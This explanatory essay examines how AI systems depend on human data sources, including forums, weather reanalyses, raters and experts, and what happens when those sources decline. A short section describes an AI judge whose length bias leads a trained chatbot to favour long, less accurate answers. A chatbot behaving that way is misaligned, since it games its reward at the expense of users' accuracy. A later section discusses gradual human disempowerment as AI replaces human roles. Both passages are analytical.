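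Honest participants may do more damage than agents, because they can use a chatbot for the hard questions and answer the rest themselves. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* examines people who do this on open-ended survey questions. It compares human answers from three pre-ChatGPT studies with answers from a language model. The model's answers were more alike and more positive, especially when they described social groups in response to sensitive questions. A researcher measuring prejudice with such answers would find less of it, and more agreement, than really exists.

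The same thing can happen when a company pays people to rate a chatbot's replies. If the raters paste the replies into another chatbot and copy its verdict, the company collects that chatbot's ratings instead of people's preferences. Some developers now use AI ratings on purpose, but they know which ratings came from people.

The first of the four links holds wherever developers still want human opinions. The second takes an unusual form, because the workers stay on the panel but stop supplying their own judgment. There is evidence that this makes the answers worse, but estimates of how often it happens are disputed, and no one has measured the effect on later models.

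### Future experts

All these sources need new people, but a laboratory or hospital can manage for years with the experts it has, so a shortage of beginners would take a long time to affect the data.

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which used records from the US payroll company ADP. Its first version reported a 13 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, which include software development and customer service. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

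The timing makes this hard to interpret. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, just as interest rates were rising and technology companies were cutting back after heavy hiring in the pandemic. Firms that cut back often stop hiring beginners first. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for part of this by comparing jobs within the same firm, which removes the effect of a bad year for the whole company, and the pattern remained when they left out technology firms. These results make AI a more likely cause but don't prove it, because a firm can have reasons unrelated to AI for hiring fewer junior programmers than junior nurses.

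Enrolment in US computer science programmes has also fallen. Fewer students may be choosing it because they expect AI to write the code, or because they have seen recent graduates struggle to find work for any of the reasons above. Enrolment totals can't separate these two explanations, and a student who switches to statistics or biology may still produce data that AI learns from.

Software is also the field where losing beginners is least likely to deprive AI of a training signal, because a computer can run a program and test whether it works. Medicine and laboratory science have fewer such tests and rely more on people who learned by doing the work themselves. In those fields, the problem might not show up in hiring figures. A hospital could train as many endoscopists as ever, but if they all learned with AI marking the screen, none would have developed the unaided skill that the Polish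 doctors seemed to lose. Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors, so their results can't show how trainees would fare. To find out, researchers would need to follow trainees who learn with AI and trainees who learn without it, then test both groups with the AI switched off.

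## Why do those who depend on a source not protect it?

AI developers would often be better off as a group if they paid to keep their sources going. But each can usually use a source without paying, and the harm from losing it may take years to appear. Economists and computer scientists have modelled this problem and disagree about whether it corrects itself.

### Ten developers and one source

Suppose ten AI developers each gain 5 a year from a source that costs 30 a year to run. Together they gain 50, so the source is worth its cost. But a developer that paid the 30 alone would lose 25, so none will. If they split the bill equally, each pays 3 and has a net gain of 2. Each would do better still if the other nine paid, because it would then keep its full gain of 5.

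Such a source is a *public good*, meaning that many can use it at once and it is hard to exclude those who don't pay. For example, a company can copy a public web page without stopping anyone else from reading it.

An all-or-nothing deal would solve the problem. If the source would close unless all ten developers paid 3, each would pay, since it would lose 5 by refusing to pay 3. But real sources usually decline gradually, as when an agency cancels some balloon launches or a newspaper loses a reporter. If the benefits shrink in proportion to the funding, each 1 that a developer gives produces about 1.67 in benefits (50/30), but the giver gets only a tenth of that, 0.17. Every developer therefore gains by giving less, whatever the others do.

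This is worse when the losses arrive slowly. Suppose the source closes and its archive loses 5 percent of its usefulness each year as the world changes. About 90 percent remains after two years (0.95²) and 36 percent after twenty. In the first year the ten developers together lose 2.5 and avoid a bill of 30, and their yearly loss doesn't exceed 30 until year 18. A company that plans three years ahead would see the closure as a saving. By the time it changed its mind, the people who ran the source would have found other jobs.

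### If prices revealed everything

Financial markets have a similar problem. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) describes traders who can either pay for research on a share or watch its price. When the research is favourable, the traders who paid for it buy the share, which raises the price and reveals the news to everyone else. If prices revealed everything in the research, paying for it would give traders no advantage, so nobody would pay. But then prices would contain no information, and research would be worth buying again. Neither situation can last, so such a market has no equilibrium.

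Real markets avoid this because prices are noisy. A price can rise because of good news or because fewer shares happen to be on sale, and an onlooker can't tell which. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, the market settles where:

onlookers' uncertainty / researchers' uncertainty = e^(2ac)

- Uncertainty is the variance of the share's return, given what each trader knows.
- c is the cost of the research.
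- a measures how much traders dislike risk.

If a × c is 0.05, the ratio is about 1.105, so traders who only watch the price face about 10.5 percent more variance than those who paid for research. That difference is just enough to justify the cost of the research. *On the Possibility of Informationally Inefficient Markets Without Noise* (2026) shows that if traders have a different attitude to risk, prices can hide some information even without noise.

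An AI answer, like a share price, passes on what some people worked out to others who didn't do the work. Li (2024), in *Is Generative AI an Existential Threat to Human Creatives?*, uses this analogy to argue that AI won't replace all human creators. If it did, it would have nothing new to learn from, its output would go stale, and fresh human work would pay again. Li therefore expects AI and human creators to coexist, much as investors who research shares coexist with those who just follow the market.

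The analogy fits finance itself best. *The Market Is the Reward* (2026) cites a study by Lopez-Lira and Tang in which GPT-4 could predict share returns from company news, but the returns became less predictable as more traders adopted language models. This suggests the reward for reading the news has fallen, though the study doesn't measure the reward for reporting it.

The analogy is weaker for most of AI's other sources. A trader with private research can profit by buying before the price moves. A volunteer who answers a programming question has no such advantage, and neither does a weather service that gives its data away. If their work becomes scarce, it may become more valuable without earning them anything. But volunteers won't stop just because the work doesn't pay.

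Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025), in *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem*, adapted the argument to publishers that live on visits to their own sites. In the version of their model without misinformation, the amount of new information produced is:

new information = [(1 − λ) × value / cost]^(1/(ε − σ))

- λ is the share of people's information-seeking time that goes through AI or other platforms instead of directly to publishers.
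- Value and cost are those of new information, and both depend on how much information society already has.
- ε and σ describe how quickly costs rise with output and how people's attention responds to more news.

In the example behind the paper's charts, ε − σ is 1, so raising λ from 0.2 to 0.4 initially cuts production by a quarter (0.6/0.8 = 0.75). The later effect on production depends on the stock of existing information, which is always going out of date. If the stock is large, a fall in it makes new information more valuable relative to its cost, which offsets part of the loss. If the stock is small, a further fall has the opposite effect, because publishers have too little to build on. A big enough temporary shock can then cause a permanent collapse.

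Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet think AI's mistakes currently slow this process, because people who don't trust an answer still check the source. More reliable AI would weaken that protection.

### A chatbot against a forum

*Braess's Paradox of Generative AI* (Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2024) models a chatbot that competes with a forum such as Stack Overflow. The title refers to the finding that building an extra road can make journeys slower. The chatbot becomes less useful the longer its company goes without retraining it, and the forum becomes less useful as people leave. In each round, people tend to choose whichever was more useful in the round before.

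In their main example, the chatbot is worth 3 to a user just after training, and its value halves every round. The forum is worth 1 if everyone uses it and nothing if nobody does. The table follows what happens if everyone starts on the chatbot and the company never retrains it:

| Round | Share using the chatbot | Average benefit that round | Total benefit so far | Total if there were no chatbot |
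|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 3.00 | 3.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 95% | 1.43 | 4.43 | 2 |
| 3 | 81% | 0.64 | 5.07 | 3 |
| 4 | 64% | 0.37 | 5.45 | 4 |
| 6 | 42% | 0.37 | 6.16 | 6 |
| 7 | 38% | 0.40 | 6.56 | 7 |

From round 3 onwards, people are worse off each round than they would be on a busy forum. By round 7 they are worse off overall. They gradually return, but the first to do so find the forum half empty.

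This outcome isn't inevitable. In the same example, a profit-maximising company retrains in 7 of 20 rounds, and users end up better off than without the chatbot. But Taitler and Ben-Porat show that in other cases the most profitable retraining schedule leaves users worse off. If an empty forum is worthless and people always choose the better option, the company can keep every user without ever retraining.

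In this model, retraining fully restores the chatbot's quality, even if hardly anyone has posted on the forum. An outdated chatbot and an empty forum hurt users, but the chatbot never runs out of training material. The model therefore leaves out the fourth link, harm to later AI systems.

That link appears in their next model, where a chatbot knows nothing about a new topic until people discuss it on the forum. *Selective Response Strategies for GenAI* (Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2025) asks whether the company could gain by sometimes declining to answer, which sends people to the forum. In its example, the chatbot declines every question on the topic for the first four of ten rounds. By round 5 it has four rounds' worth of forum questions to learn from, instead of the roughly three it would have if it had always answered. Its accuracy is then 70 percent instead of 59, and it attracts 88 percent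 of users instead of 71. Over all ten rounds, the company's revenue is about 5 percent higher and users are about 8 percent better off.

The result for users is encouraging, but the company's gain in the example depends on the assumption that revenue rises with the square of the chatbot's share of users, so that doubling the share quadruples revenue. If revenue were proportional to that share, the same four rounds of silence would reduce revenue by about 15 percent.

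The model also has only one AI company. If there were several, a person turned away by one chatbot could ask another. Taitler and Ben-Porat acknowledge that every company might then want the fresh data but be unwilling to lose users to get it. The ten developers face the same problem, except that here contributing means losing customers.

An AI company could instead propose selected questions to the forum, which would decide which to accept. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) tests this scheme. Even when neither side knew everything about the other, the forum got up to 70 percent of the benefit it would have had with full information, and the AI company got up to 63 percent.

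### Knowledge as a by-product

People also add to shared knowledge unintentionally when they study their own problems. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models what happens if AI makes that study seem unnecessary. In the model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. Studying a case produces some of each. The person who studies benefits from understanding the case, but the contribution to general knowledge mostly helps others, so people ignore it when they decide how hard to study.

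In the main version of the model, AI gives advice only about particular cases. People who get good advice study less, and general knowledge grows more slowly. Because the world keeps changing, it also goes out of date:

1 / (next period's knowledge) = 1 / (K + A) + s

K is the present stock of general knowledge, measured by how precise it is. A is what people's study adds, and s is how much the world changes. The next period's stock is 1/(1/(K + A) + s). Suppose K is 5, A is 5 and s is 0.1. The next stock is then 1/(1/10 + 0.1) = 1/0.2 = 5, so the stock doesn't change. If AI halves A to 2.5, the stock gradually falls to about 3.9.

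The decline may continue, because less general knowledge also makes study less rewarding. Knowing a patient's symptoms is of little use to someone who doesn't understand the disease. People therefore study even less, and general knowledge falls further.

Whether knowledge disappears altogether depends on how strongly people respond to a smaller reward. When the stock is already very small, halving it has two effects. The study needed to maintain it falls to a quarter, and the reward for studying falls to about 71 percent (1/√2). The elasticity of effort, ε, is the percentage by which people cut their effort when the reward falls by 1 percent. Their effort therefore falls to about 0.71^ε of what it was:

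- If ε is 2, effort falls to a half, which is more than the quarter needed, so knowledge recovers.
- If ε is 6, effort falls to an eighth, which is too little, so knowledge drains away.

The dividing line is 4, since 0.71⁴ is about a quarter. Above 4, general knowledge has a tipping point. A stock larger than the tipping point sustains itself, and a smaller one eventually vanishes. More accurate AI raises the tipping point, and beyond a certain accuracy general knowledge collapses from any starting stock. Below 4 there is no tipping point, but better AI advice still reduces general knowledge. In both cases, under a mild technical condition, people's long-run welfare is highest when AI advice is only moderately accurate. Better sharing of what people learn always helps.

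The collapse is a theoretical possibility, as Acemoglu and colleagues did not fit their model to data. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that the crucial elasticity is unmeasured. A value above 4 would be very high, since a 10 percent cut in the reward would then reduce effort by more than a third. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves say that professional standards, such as compulsory years of medical training, should make effort less elastic. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, criticises the model for assuming that generations are identical and do not overlap, and argues that including older people would change its stability results.

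Another objection is that AI can produce general knowledge itself, as it already does in mathematics. Acemoglu and colleagues added a fixed amount of AI-made knowledge to their model each period. The stock of general knowledge then never reached zero, but more accurate advice still reduced it.

The model also keeps the accuracy of AI advice fixed, even as general knowledge disappears. Losing that knowledge would be bad for people, but the model isn't evidence that AI would undermine itself.

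### Will scarcity bring the money back?

A more hopeful view is that the problem corrects itself, because a source becomes more valuable as it grows scarce, and eventually someone will pay for it. Li makes a version of this argument about human creators. Some AI companies already pay for journalism. *Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz warns AI's hunger for internet comments could degrade* (Gioino, 2026) gives OpenAI's deal with News Corp as an example.

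But a source can become more valuable without anyone having a reason to pay for it alone. If each of the ten developers gained 15 a year from the source instead of 5, together they would gain 150, five times its cost of 30, but none would gain enough to justify paying the full cost. If one dominant developer instead gained 40 of the original 50, it would pay the 30 even if the other nine paid nothing.

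Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet likewise suggest that a monopoly AI company would avoid taking so much traffic that its sources stopped producing, while competing companies might not. They leave this for future research. One drawback of relying on a monopolist is that it may keep the information it funds secret. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) notes that near-monopolists were important funders of information even before AI, but expects AI to give them more reason for secrecy.

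When money does go back to creators, it may not go to the work that AI most needs. *Market Design for AI* (2026) finds an "originality penalty" in its model. AI companies prefer representative data, so the market weakens original creators' incentives more than those of creators who follow trends.

The correction can also be partial. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) models people who can do a job themselves, use AI or contribute nothing. When AI output deteriorates badly without human work, some people keep doing the job themselves alongside those who use AI if the payoff from human work is high, but if it is low, human work disappears, leaving only people who use AI and people who contribute nothing.

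Those who depend on a source also need to see the damage quickly if they are to correct it. If the analyses that AI weather forecasts start from stopped, the forecasts would get worse the same day, and governments would know what to restore. A coding model trained on too little material about new software gets worse more gradually, and its developer may not trace the problem to a forum that people stopped using years earlier. When local news declines, people may never notice which facts are missing.

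Even a buyer who notices in time may not be able to repair the damage with money. A laboratory that skips a protein this year can usually study it next year. A forum is harder to revive, because many people need to return at about the same time. Some losses are permanent. If a government stopped launching weather balloons in 2027 and started again in 2035, every later reanalysis would lack the readings from the years in between.

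## Can AI systems outgrow their sources, and what would be lost?

AI systems have already outgrown human examples in some games, and they have made much progress toward doing so in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check their work. They still need people to record how the world changes and to tell them what people want. An AI system that no longer needs its sources can't undermine itself by weakening them, but the people who used to supply it could lose skills, public knowledge and some of their influence.

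### Learning from a verifier

The simplest way to do without human examples is self-play, in which a system plays against copies of itself. In Go, the rules decide who won, and training makes the winner's moves more likely in the next game. The opponent improves along with the system, so the system always has useful games to learn from. In 2017, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules. After three days of self-play, it won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had learned partly from human games and defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

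Reinforcement learning with a verifier does something similar for problems that have no opponent. A language model attempts the same problem several times, and a proof checker or test suite marks each attempt 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. A common method then compares each attempt with the others:

adjustment = score of the attempt − average score of all the attempts

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem, scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and two pass. The average score is 0.25, so each passing attempt gets an adjustment of +0.75 and each failing one gets −0.25, and training makes the passing attempts more likely. If all eight fail, every adjustment is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

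The model therefore has to succeed sometimes before this training can help. If it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, 64 attempts will include a success only about 6 percent of the time. A model that had never been trained on any mathematics would almost never produce a valid proof, so developers still start with human text. But most of that text already exists, and theorems don't go out of date.

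The best example of how far this can go is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, made the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. There was no paper for people to read, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The day after the release, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, confirmed that the code proves the hypothesis. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes their statement of "full confidence" in it.

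No team of human referees could have checked that much mathematics line by line. Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that Lean is also a far stricter test than asking another language model whether an argument looks convincing.

People still did important work. Alpöge guided Claude for months, and the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. The checkers also had to determine whether the formal statement in Mathlib means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, which Lean can't check, and whether the proof exploited a bug in Lean. But AI may soon need less guidance. Torres cites a *Quanta Magazine* report that OpenAI released 377 results in October 2026, most of which came from a single prompt.

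The first of the four links, that AI still needs the source, is therefore weakening in mathematics. AI developers still depend on the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, but this dependence is much smaller than needing a steady supply of new human proofs, because a correct definition stays correct.

### Private conversations as training data

AI companies can also learn from their own users. Suppose someone asks a coding agent to repair a program, runs the repaired version and pastes in the error message. The agent tries again, and this time the user moves on to another task. The session is evidence that the first repair was wrong and the second was right, although the company paid nobody to label either. The company can train its next model to prefer the second repair, or turn the fault into a test problem.

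Some of these signals are ambiguous, since a user who stops replying may be satisfied or may have given up. But unlike an old archive of forum posts, the records cover new software as soon as people start using it.

AI systems that learn from private records still depend on human sources, because their users are now the source. The quality of those records also depends on users noticing mistakes. Suppose a model gets 100 of every 1,000 answers wrong and users catch 80 of those mistakes. The other 20 look like successes and make up about 2 percent of the 920 answers that users accept. If users become less skilled and catch only 40 mistakes, they accept 60 wrong answers, or about 6 percent of 960. A company could therefore collect more data every year while the quality of that data got worse.

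### AI ratings in place of human ones

Chatbots learned much of their behaviour from people who compared two replies and chose the better one. With AI feedback, another model makes the choice, usually by following principles the developer wrote. This is much cheaper than paying people, so a developer can collect far more comparisons.

A standard formula describes how such choices depend on the judge's scores for the two replies:

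probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Suppose an AI judge effectively gives 1 point for a correct answer and 1.5 points for a long one. A long wrong answer then beats a short correct one by half a point, and the judge chooses it about 62 percent of the time. A chatbot trained on these ratings will learn to write long answers, even if they are somewhat less accurate. Collecting more ratings wouldn't remove the bias, as with a biased filter for synthetic data.

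People are biased too, and some paid raters may be copying a chatbot's verdict. AI feedback would do little harm if AI judges had roughly the same preferences as the people they replaced, but there is some evidence that they don't. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK for their views on three topics before and after they read Reddit comments. Six language models then tried to reproduce each person's answers from a profile of that person's demographics and personality.

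All six models took neutral positions too often. They changed their views more often than people did, but by smaller amounts, and they failed to rank the comments by how convincing people found them. That is a bad sign for AI feedback, which relies on a model to judge what people would think of a reply. However, imitating a particular person is harder than choosing the reply that most users would prefer, so these models may be better raters than the results suggest.

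Developers can check for such biases by comparing a sample of AI ratings with human ones. They may need far fewer human ratings than before, but they still need some for this comparison.

### Tasks that a computer can't check

Many important tasks have no verifier. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verifiable results and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

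Similarly, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to such work because nobody can define success exactly or it takes too long to confirm. A model can attempt a proof 64 times in an afternoon, but it may take years to learn whether a new line of research was worth pursuing.

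Companies' own records suggest that everyday work is also harder for AI than benchmarks imply. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates of the longest tasks that models can complete 80 percent of the time. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 times as long as the figure from OpenAI's internal use and 41 times as long as Google's. The benchmark figures are extrapolated from another set of scores, so the exact ratios mean little, but the conversion alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

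The gap could still close. Skills models learn from checkable problems may carry over to other work, and better AI judges could replace a verifier. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly and plan to repeat their tests regularly. Poor results on open-ended tasks in 2026 are therefore weak evidence that AI will always need human examples of such work.

AI's need for facts about a changing world looks more permanent. An AI agent could write the minutes of a council meeting from a recording, but it would still need access to the meeting. Weather models trained directly on observations still need working instruments.

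People are also the only source of information about what they want. A model might predict that a town's residents would rather have a park than a car park, but only the residents can confirm this, so at some point somebody has to ask them, and ask again when their circumstances change. Pohl and colleagues conclude that simulations of how people change their minds are unreliable unless the simulations start from realistic views. A better model could reduce the number of people a developer has to ask, but the developer would still have to ask some.

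### Losing an independent check

People might still need a source to check AI, even if AI no longer needed it for training. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, says the ability to check AI systems is growing more slowly than their capabilities, and calls for public, standardised tests. Taylor runs an AI company and previously set up the US government's centre for AI standards.

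A human check on an AI system is most valuable when its errors are unrelated to the AI's. Suppose an AI system reads 1,000 medical scans and gets 50 wrong. A doctor who learned without AI and catches 90 percent of its mistakes would leave 5. A doctor who learned from the same AI and shares half of its blind spots would miss all 25 of the shared errors and 10 percent of the other 25, leaving about 28. The second doctor could be just as careful as the first, and the hospital would still have more than five times as many undetected errors.

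In mathematics, the loss is more of understanding than of safety, because Lean checks proofs without relying on Claude's judgment. The *Quanta* report that Torres cites predicted that mathematicians would accept the Riemann proof before anyone understood it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks extracting the proof's ideas will take years.

Independent checks are harder still when knowledge moves from public websites into AI companies' private records, which outsiders can't read or correct. Researchers studying how chatbots affect people have the same problem. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) used WildChat, a public collection of 837,989 conversations recorded over a year by a site that gave people access to ChatGPT. They acknowledge that AI companies could run a much better study, with more data and randomised experiments. But a company may not want to publish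 evidence that its product does harm.

### Restarting a source

A government that closes a weather centre can keep the centre's code, manuals and data, but whether it could reopen the centre depends on how much the staff knew that they had never written down.

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) studied this problem in nuclear weapons design, in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. Explicit knowledge, as they define it in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, can be put into words or symbols, so people can store and copy it. Tacit knowledge is what people haven't put into words, and perhaps can't, such as how to ride a bicycle. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that if weapons design stopped and the last designers taught nobody, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense have been "uninvented", and building them again would partly mean reinventing them.

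They describe their main evidence in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. The Soviet project had excellent physicists and Stalin's full support, but it took four years to copy the bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the Americans to copy it, even with help from scientists who had worked on the original.

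These delays weren't all due to missing skills. The Soviet Union was rebuilding after a devastating war and had to produce its own plutonium, an enormous job. The British case also complicates the argument, because some of the people with tacit knowledge were there to help. But they had worked on only parts of a project that needed several thousand staff, and couldn't supply every skill it had used.

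MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed weapons designers at two American laboratories. The designers had simulation programs of up to a million lines of code, but insisted that their work still required human judgment. By then, the United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers, and the number was falling quickly.

A later American case comes closer to restarting a closed source. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, needed a classified material called Fogbank to refurbish an old warhead, but it had closed the original plant years earlier. GAO, the federal auditor, reported in 2009 that problems with making Fogbank had cost $69 million and helped delay the first refurbished warhead by a year. According to a page from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the agency responded that the retirement of many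 experienced staff had made the job harder, but that it had solved the problems and the new material was at least as good as the old. GAO also blamed poor records, so the loss of tacit knowledge wasn't the only cause. The case shows that a rich organisation can recover a lost skill, though doing so can be slow and expensive.

A weather centre would probably be harder to restart than a factory that makes one material, because it relies on many kinds of specialist who learned from each other. A manual that lists the satellite sensors the centre no longer trusts may not explain how an experienced scientist recognised that one of them was going wrong.

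AI could make restarting easier, because coding agents can read old programs and explain them to new staff. Their records of specialists at work may also capture habits that nobody thought to write in a manual. This would help most with work on a computer, and less with skills such as handling a fragile instrument or with anything a specialist does without consulting an AI.

### When people learn from a model that learns from them

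Even a carefully preserved supply of human data may become less useful if AI changes how people think. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) argues that developers can remove AI-written text from their training data, but can't recover how people would have behaved without AI. A person might write an essay without help and still repeat a view they got from a chatbot.

Qiu and colleagues call one possible result "lock-in", where a group settles on a set of beliefs and can no longer correct them. In their mathematical model, people estimate a quantity by making observations and consulting a language model, which learns from everyone's current beliefs. People treat its answers as independent evidence, although the answers partly repeat what they told it, so they count some of their own evidence twice. The language model then learns from their inflated confidence, and the cycle repeats.

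The group locks in a false belief if:

n × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

- n is the number of people who use the language model.
- λ₁ is how much weight the language model gives to each person's belief, where 1 means full trust.
- λ₂ is how much weight each person gives to the language model's answer.

Suppose there are 100 people and both weights are 0.11, so the number of people times the two weights is 1.21. Each time a belief passes from the people to the language model and back, its apparent support grows by 21 percent. After ten round trips, that support is about 6.7 times as strong. New observations add support only at a steady rate, so they soon count for little against the group's early beliefs, including its early mistakes. If both weights are 0.09, the product is 0.81. Ten round trips then shrink the old support to about 12 percent of its original strength, and new observations can correct the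 group.

With a million users, weights of just over 0.001 would be enough for lock-in. This may overstate how likely lock-in is, because Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust an opinion less when it comes from a larger group. Their analysis also leaves out fact-checking and anything a language model learns without people. In mathematics, for example, a verifier would break the loop because it rejects a false proof however many people believe it. Political and moral beliefs are more exposed because they have no such check.

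Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 artificial users, all played by a small OpenAI model. The users held views on a political or social topic and consulted an "authority" that had formed its opinion from theirs. On each of four topics, the group ended up close to one extreme. Language models can therefore behave this way, but Pohl and colleagues found that such models are poor at imitating how people change their minds, so the simulation is weak evidence about real users.

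The evidence from real people comes from WildChat, where Qiu and colleagues measured how varied the ideas were in users' messages about morality, politics and religion. If the loop exists, variety should start to fall faster when a new version of ChatGPT, trained on newer human data, replaces an old one. On their main measure, this happened at all three updates they could test. But over the year, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. When the researchers followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures suggested that updates reduced variety, but only two results were statistically significant.

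Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. People's messages also don't necessarily show what they believe. If a new version is better at writing speeches, for example, more people may ask for speeches on the same few topics without having changed their views.

Developers might preserve more variety by letting a model adapt to each user. In the mathematical model in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026), a single feedback loop shared by everyone left the least variety in how people write, and personalised feedback left the most. Qiu and colleagues object that personalisation would only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. Both claims could be true, since people could still differ from each other while each became more certain of their own mistakes.

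Keeping people involved may help as well. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment in which groups revised stories. AI-only groups lost variety, while mixed groups of people and AI balanced creativity and variety better. If this result holds more widely, developers have a reason to keep human contributors even after AI can do their work.

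### Would institutions still serve people?

As long as an AI company needs a source, it has some reason to help keep it going, even if it leaves others to pay for it. It loses that reason once its systems can do without the source. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about society as a whole, that governments, economies and cultures serve people partly because they need people to function. If AI replaced people in most of their roles, these institutions could stop serving human interests without any AI system trying to seize power.

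People influence institutions deliberately, for example by voting, striking or refusing to buy a product. Kulveit and colleagues think the indirect influence people have because institutions need them may matter more. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because companies need their work. About 60 percent of US national income has gone to workers for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and some soldiers and officials may refuse a cruel order. If AI did most of the work, generated most of the tax revenue and ran the security forces, a government would have much less to lose by mistreating its citizens.

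Their closest real example is the "rentier state", a country whose government lives on income such as oil revenue. Such a government depends less on taxing its citizens and can often ignore them. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. Many governments also treat retired people well even though they do little paid work, partly because they vote. These examples suggest that strong democratic institutions can survive when a government doesn't depend economically on its citizens. However, Norway's government still needs human officials and police, and retired people live among workers who expect to retire, so neither case shows what would happen if almost nobody's work were needed.

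Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if people noticed what was happening, they might not be able to stop it, because companies profiting from AI could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Governments could tax those companies and share out the money, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a convincing plan to prevent this.

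Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds the account too mechanical. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. In his view, they describe a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition, even though people have often organised against technologies or chosen not to use them. He is right that Kulveit and colleagues say more about why resistance might fail than about how it might succeed. But he also expects that the approach of very powerful AI could itself set off major social conflict.

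Kapoor and colleagues argue that people and organisations change slowly, and that this will limit the pace of AI's effects more than AI's capabilities will. Slow change would give governments more time to respond, but it could also make each small loss of influence easier to ignore.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument could partly come true long before AI can replace most workers, because students may avoid a profession they expect AI to take over, and employers may stop training beginners in it. If AI does take over the profession, society loses people who could have checked the AI or restarted the work without it. If it doesn't, AI will still need those people's knowledge, and too few of them will be left to supply it.

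## Who could pay to keep the sources going?

Governments already pay for most of the weather data that AI forecasters learn from, which keeps the data open to everyone. Websites rarely get public funding, so many owners have tried to charge AI companies. Some have made good deals, but the money often doesn't reach the people who wrote the material.

| Way of paying | Who pays | Who receives the money | Does it reach the people who produce the signal? | What access is lost? |
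|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes | Governments | Public agencies | Yes, as wages and equipment | None |
| Delivery charges | Heavy users | Whoever runs the service | At ECMWF yes, at Wikipedia no | Little, if the free version is good |
| Licences | Mostly large AI companies | Website owners and publishers | Sometimes | Owners may close material that was open |
| Crawler charges | Companies that agree to pay | Website owners | The owner decides | Archives and researchers may be shut out too |
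| Compulsory payment | Every company the law covers | Usually copyright owners | Depends on how the money is shared | Depends on the law |

### European public money

ECMWF had operating revenue of £189.2 million in 2024, according to its *Financial Statements of Account 2024*. About a third came from its 23 member states and 12 co-operating states. The other main sources were outside programmes and sales of forecasts and data.

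The most important outside programme for AI is Copernicus, the European Union's Earth observation programme. ECMWF runs the Copernicus climate service, which pays for ERA5 and ERA6 and gives the data away. An AI company in California can therefore train for free on ERA5, which European taxpayers fund.

The present agreement between ECMWF and the EU ends in December 2028, and ERA6 may not be finished by then. Hersbach and colleagues report that the blocks of data starting in 2007 and 2017 were already in production and that those starting in 1987 and 1997 were due to follow. ECMWF plans for ERA6 to go back to at least 1950. The earliest decades and the regular updates may both need money from the EU's next long-term budget.

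Copernicus also can't fully protect ERA6, because it doesn't pay for all the observations that go into a reanalysis. AFP's *US cuts in funding risk climate research 'blind' spots* (2026) reports that the climate service relies partly on data from US agencies.

According to ECMWF's accounts, its council gave £8.4 million to a four-year machine learning project in 2023. That is about £2.1 million a year, or 1 percent of ECMWF's 2024 revenue. The money came from an earlier surplus, so it wasn't taken from physics-based work or any other team. After the four years, ECMWF expects to continue the project by "reallocating resources as appropriate", so AI may start to compete with other work for the same budget from about 2027.

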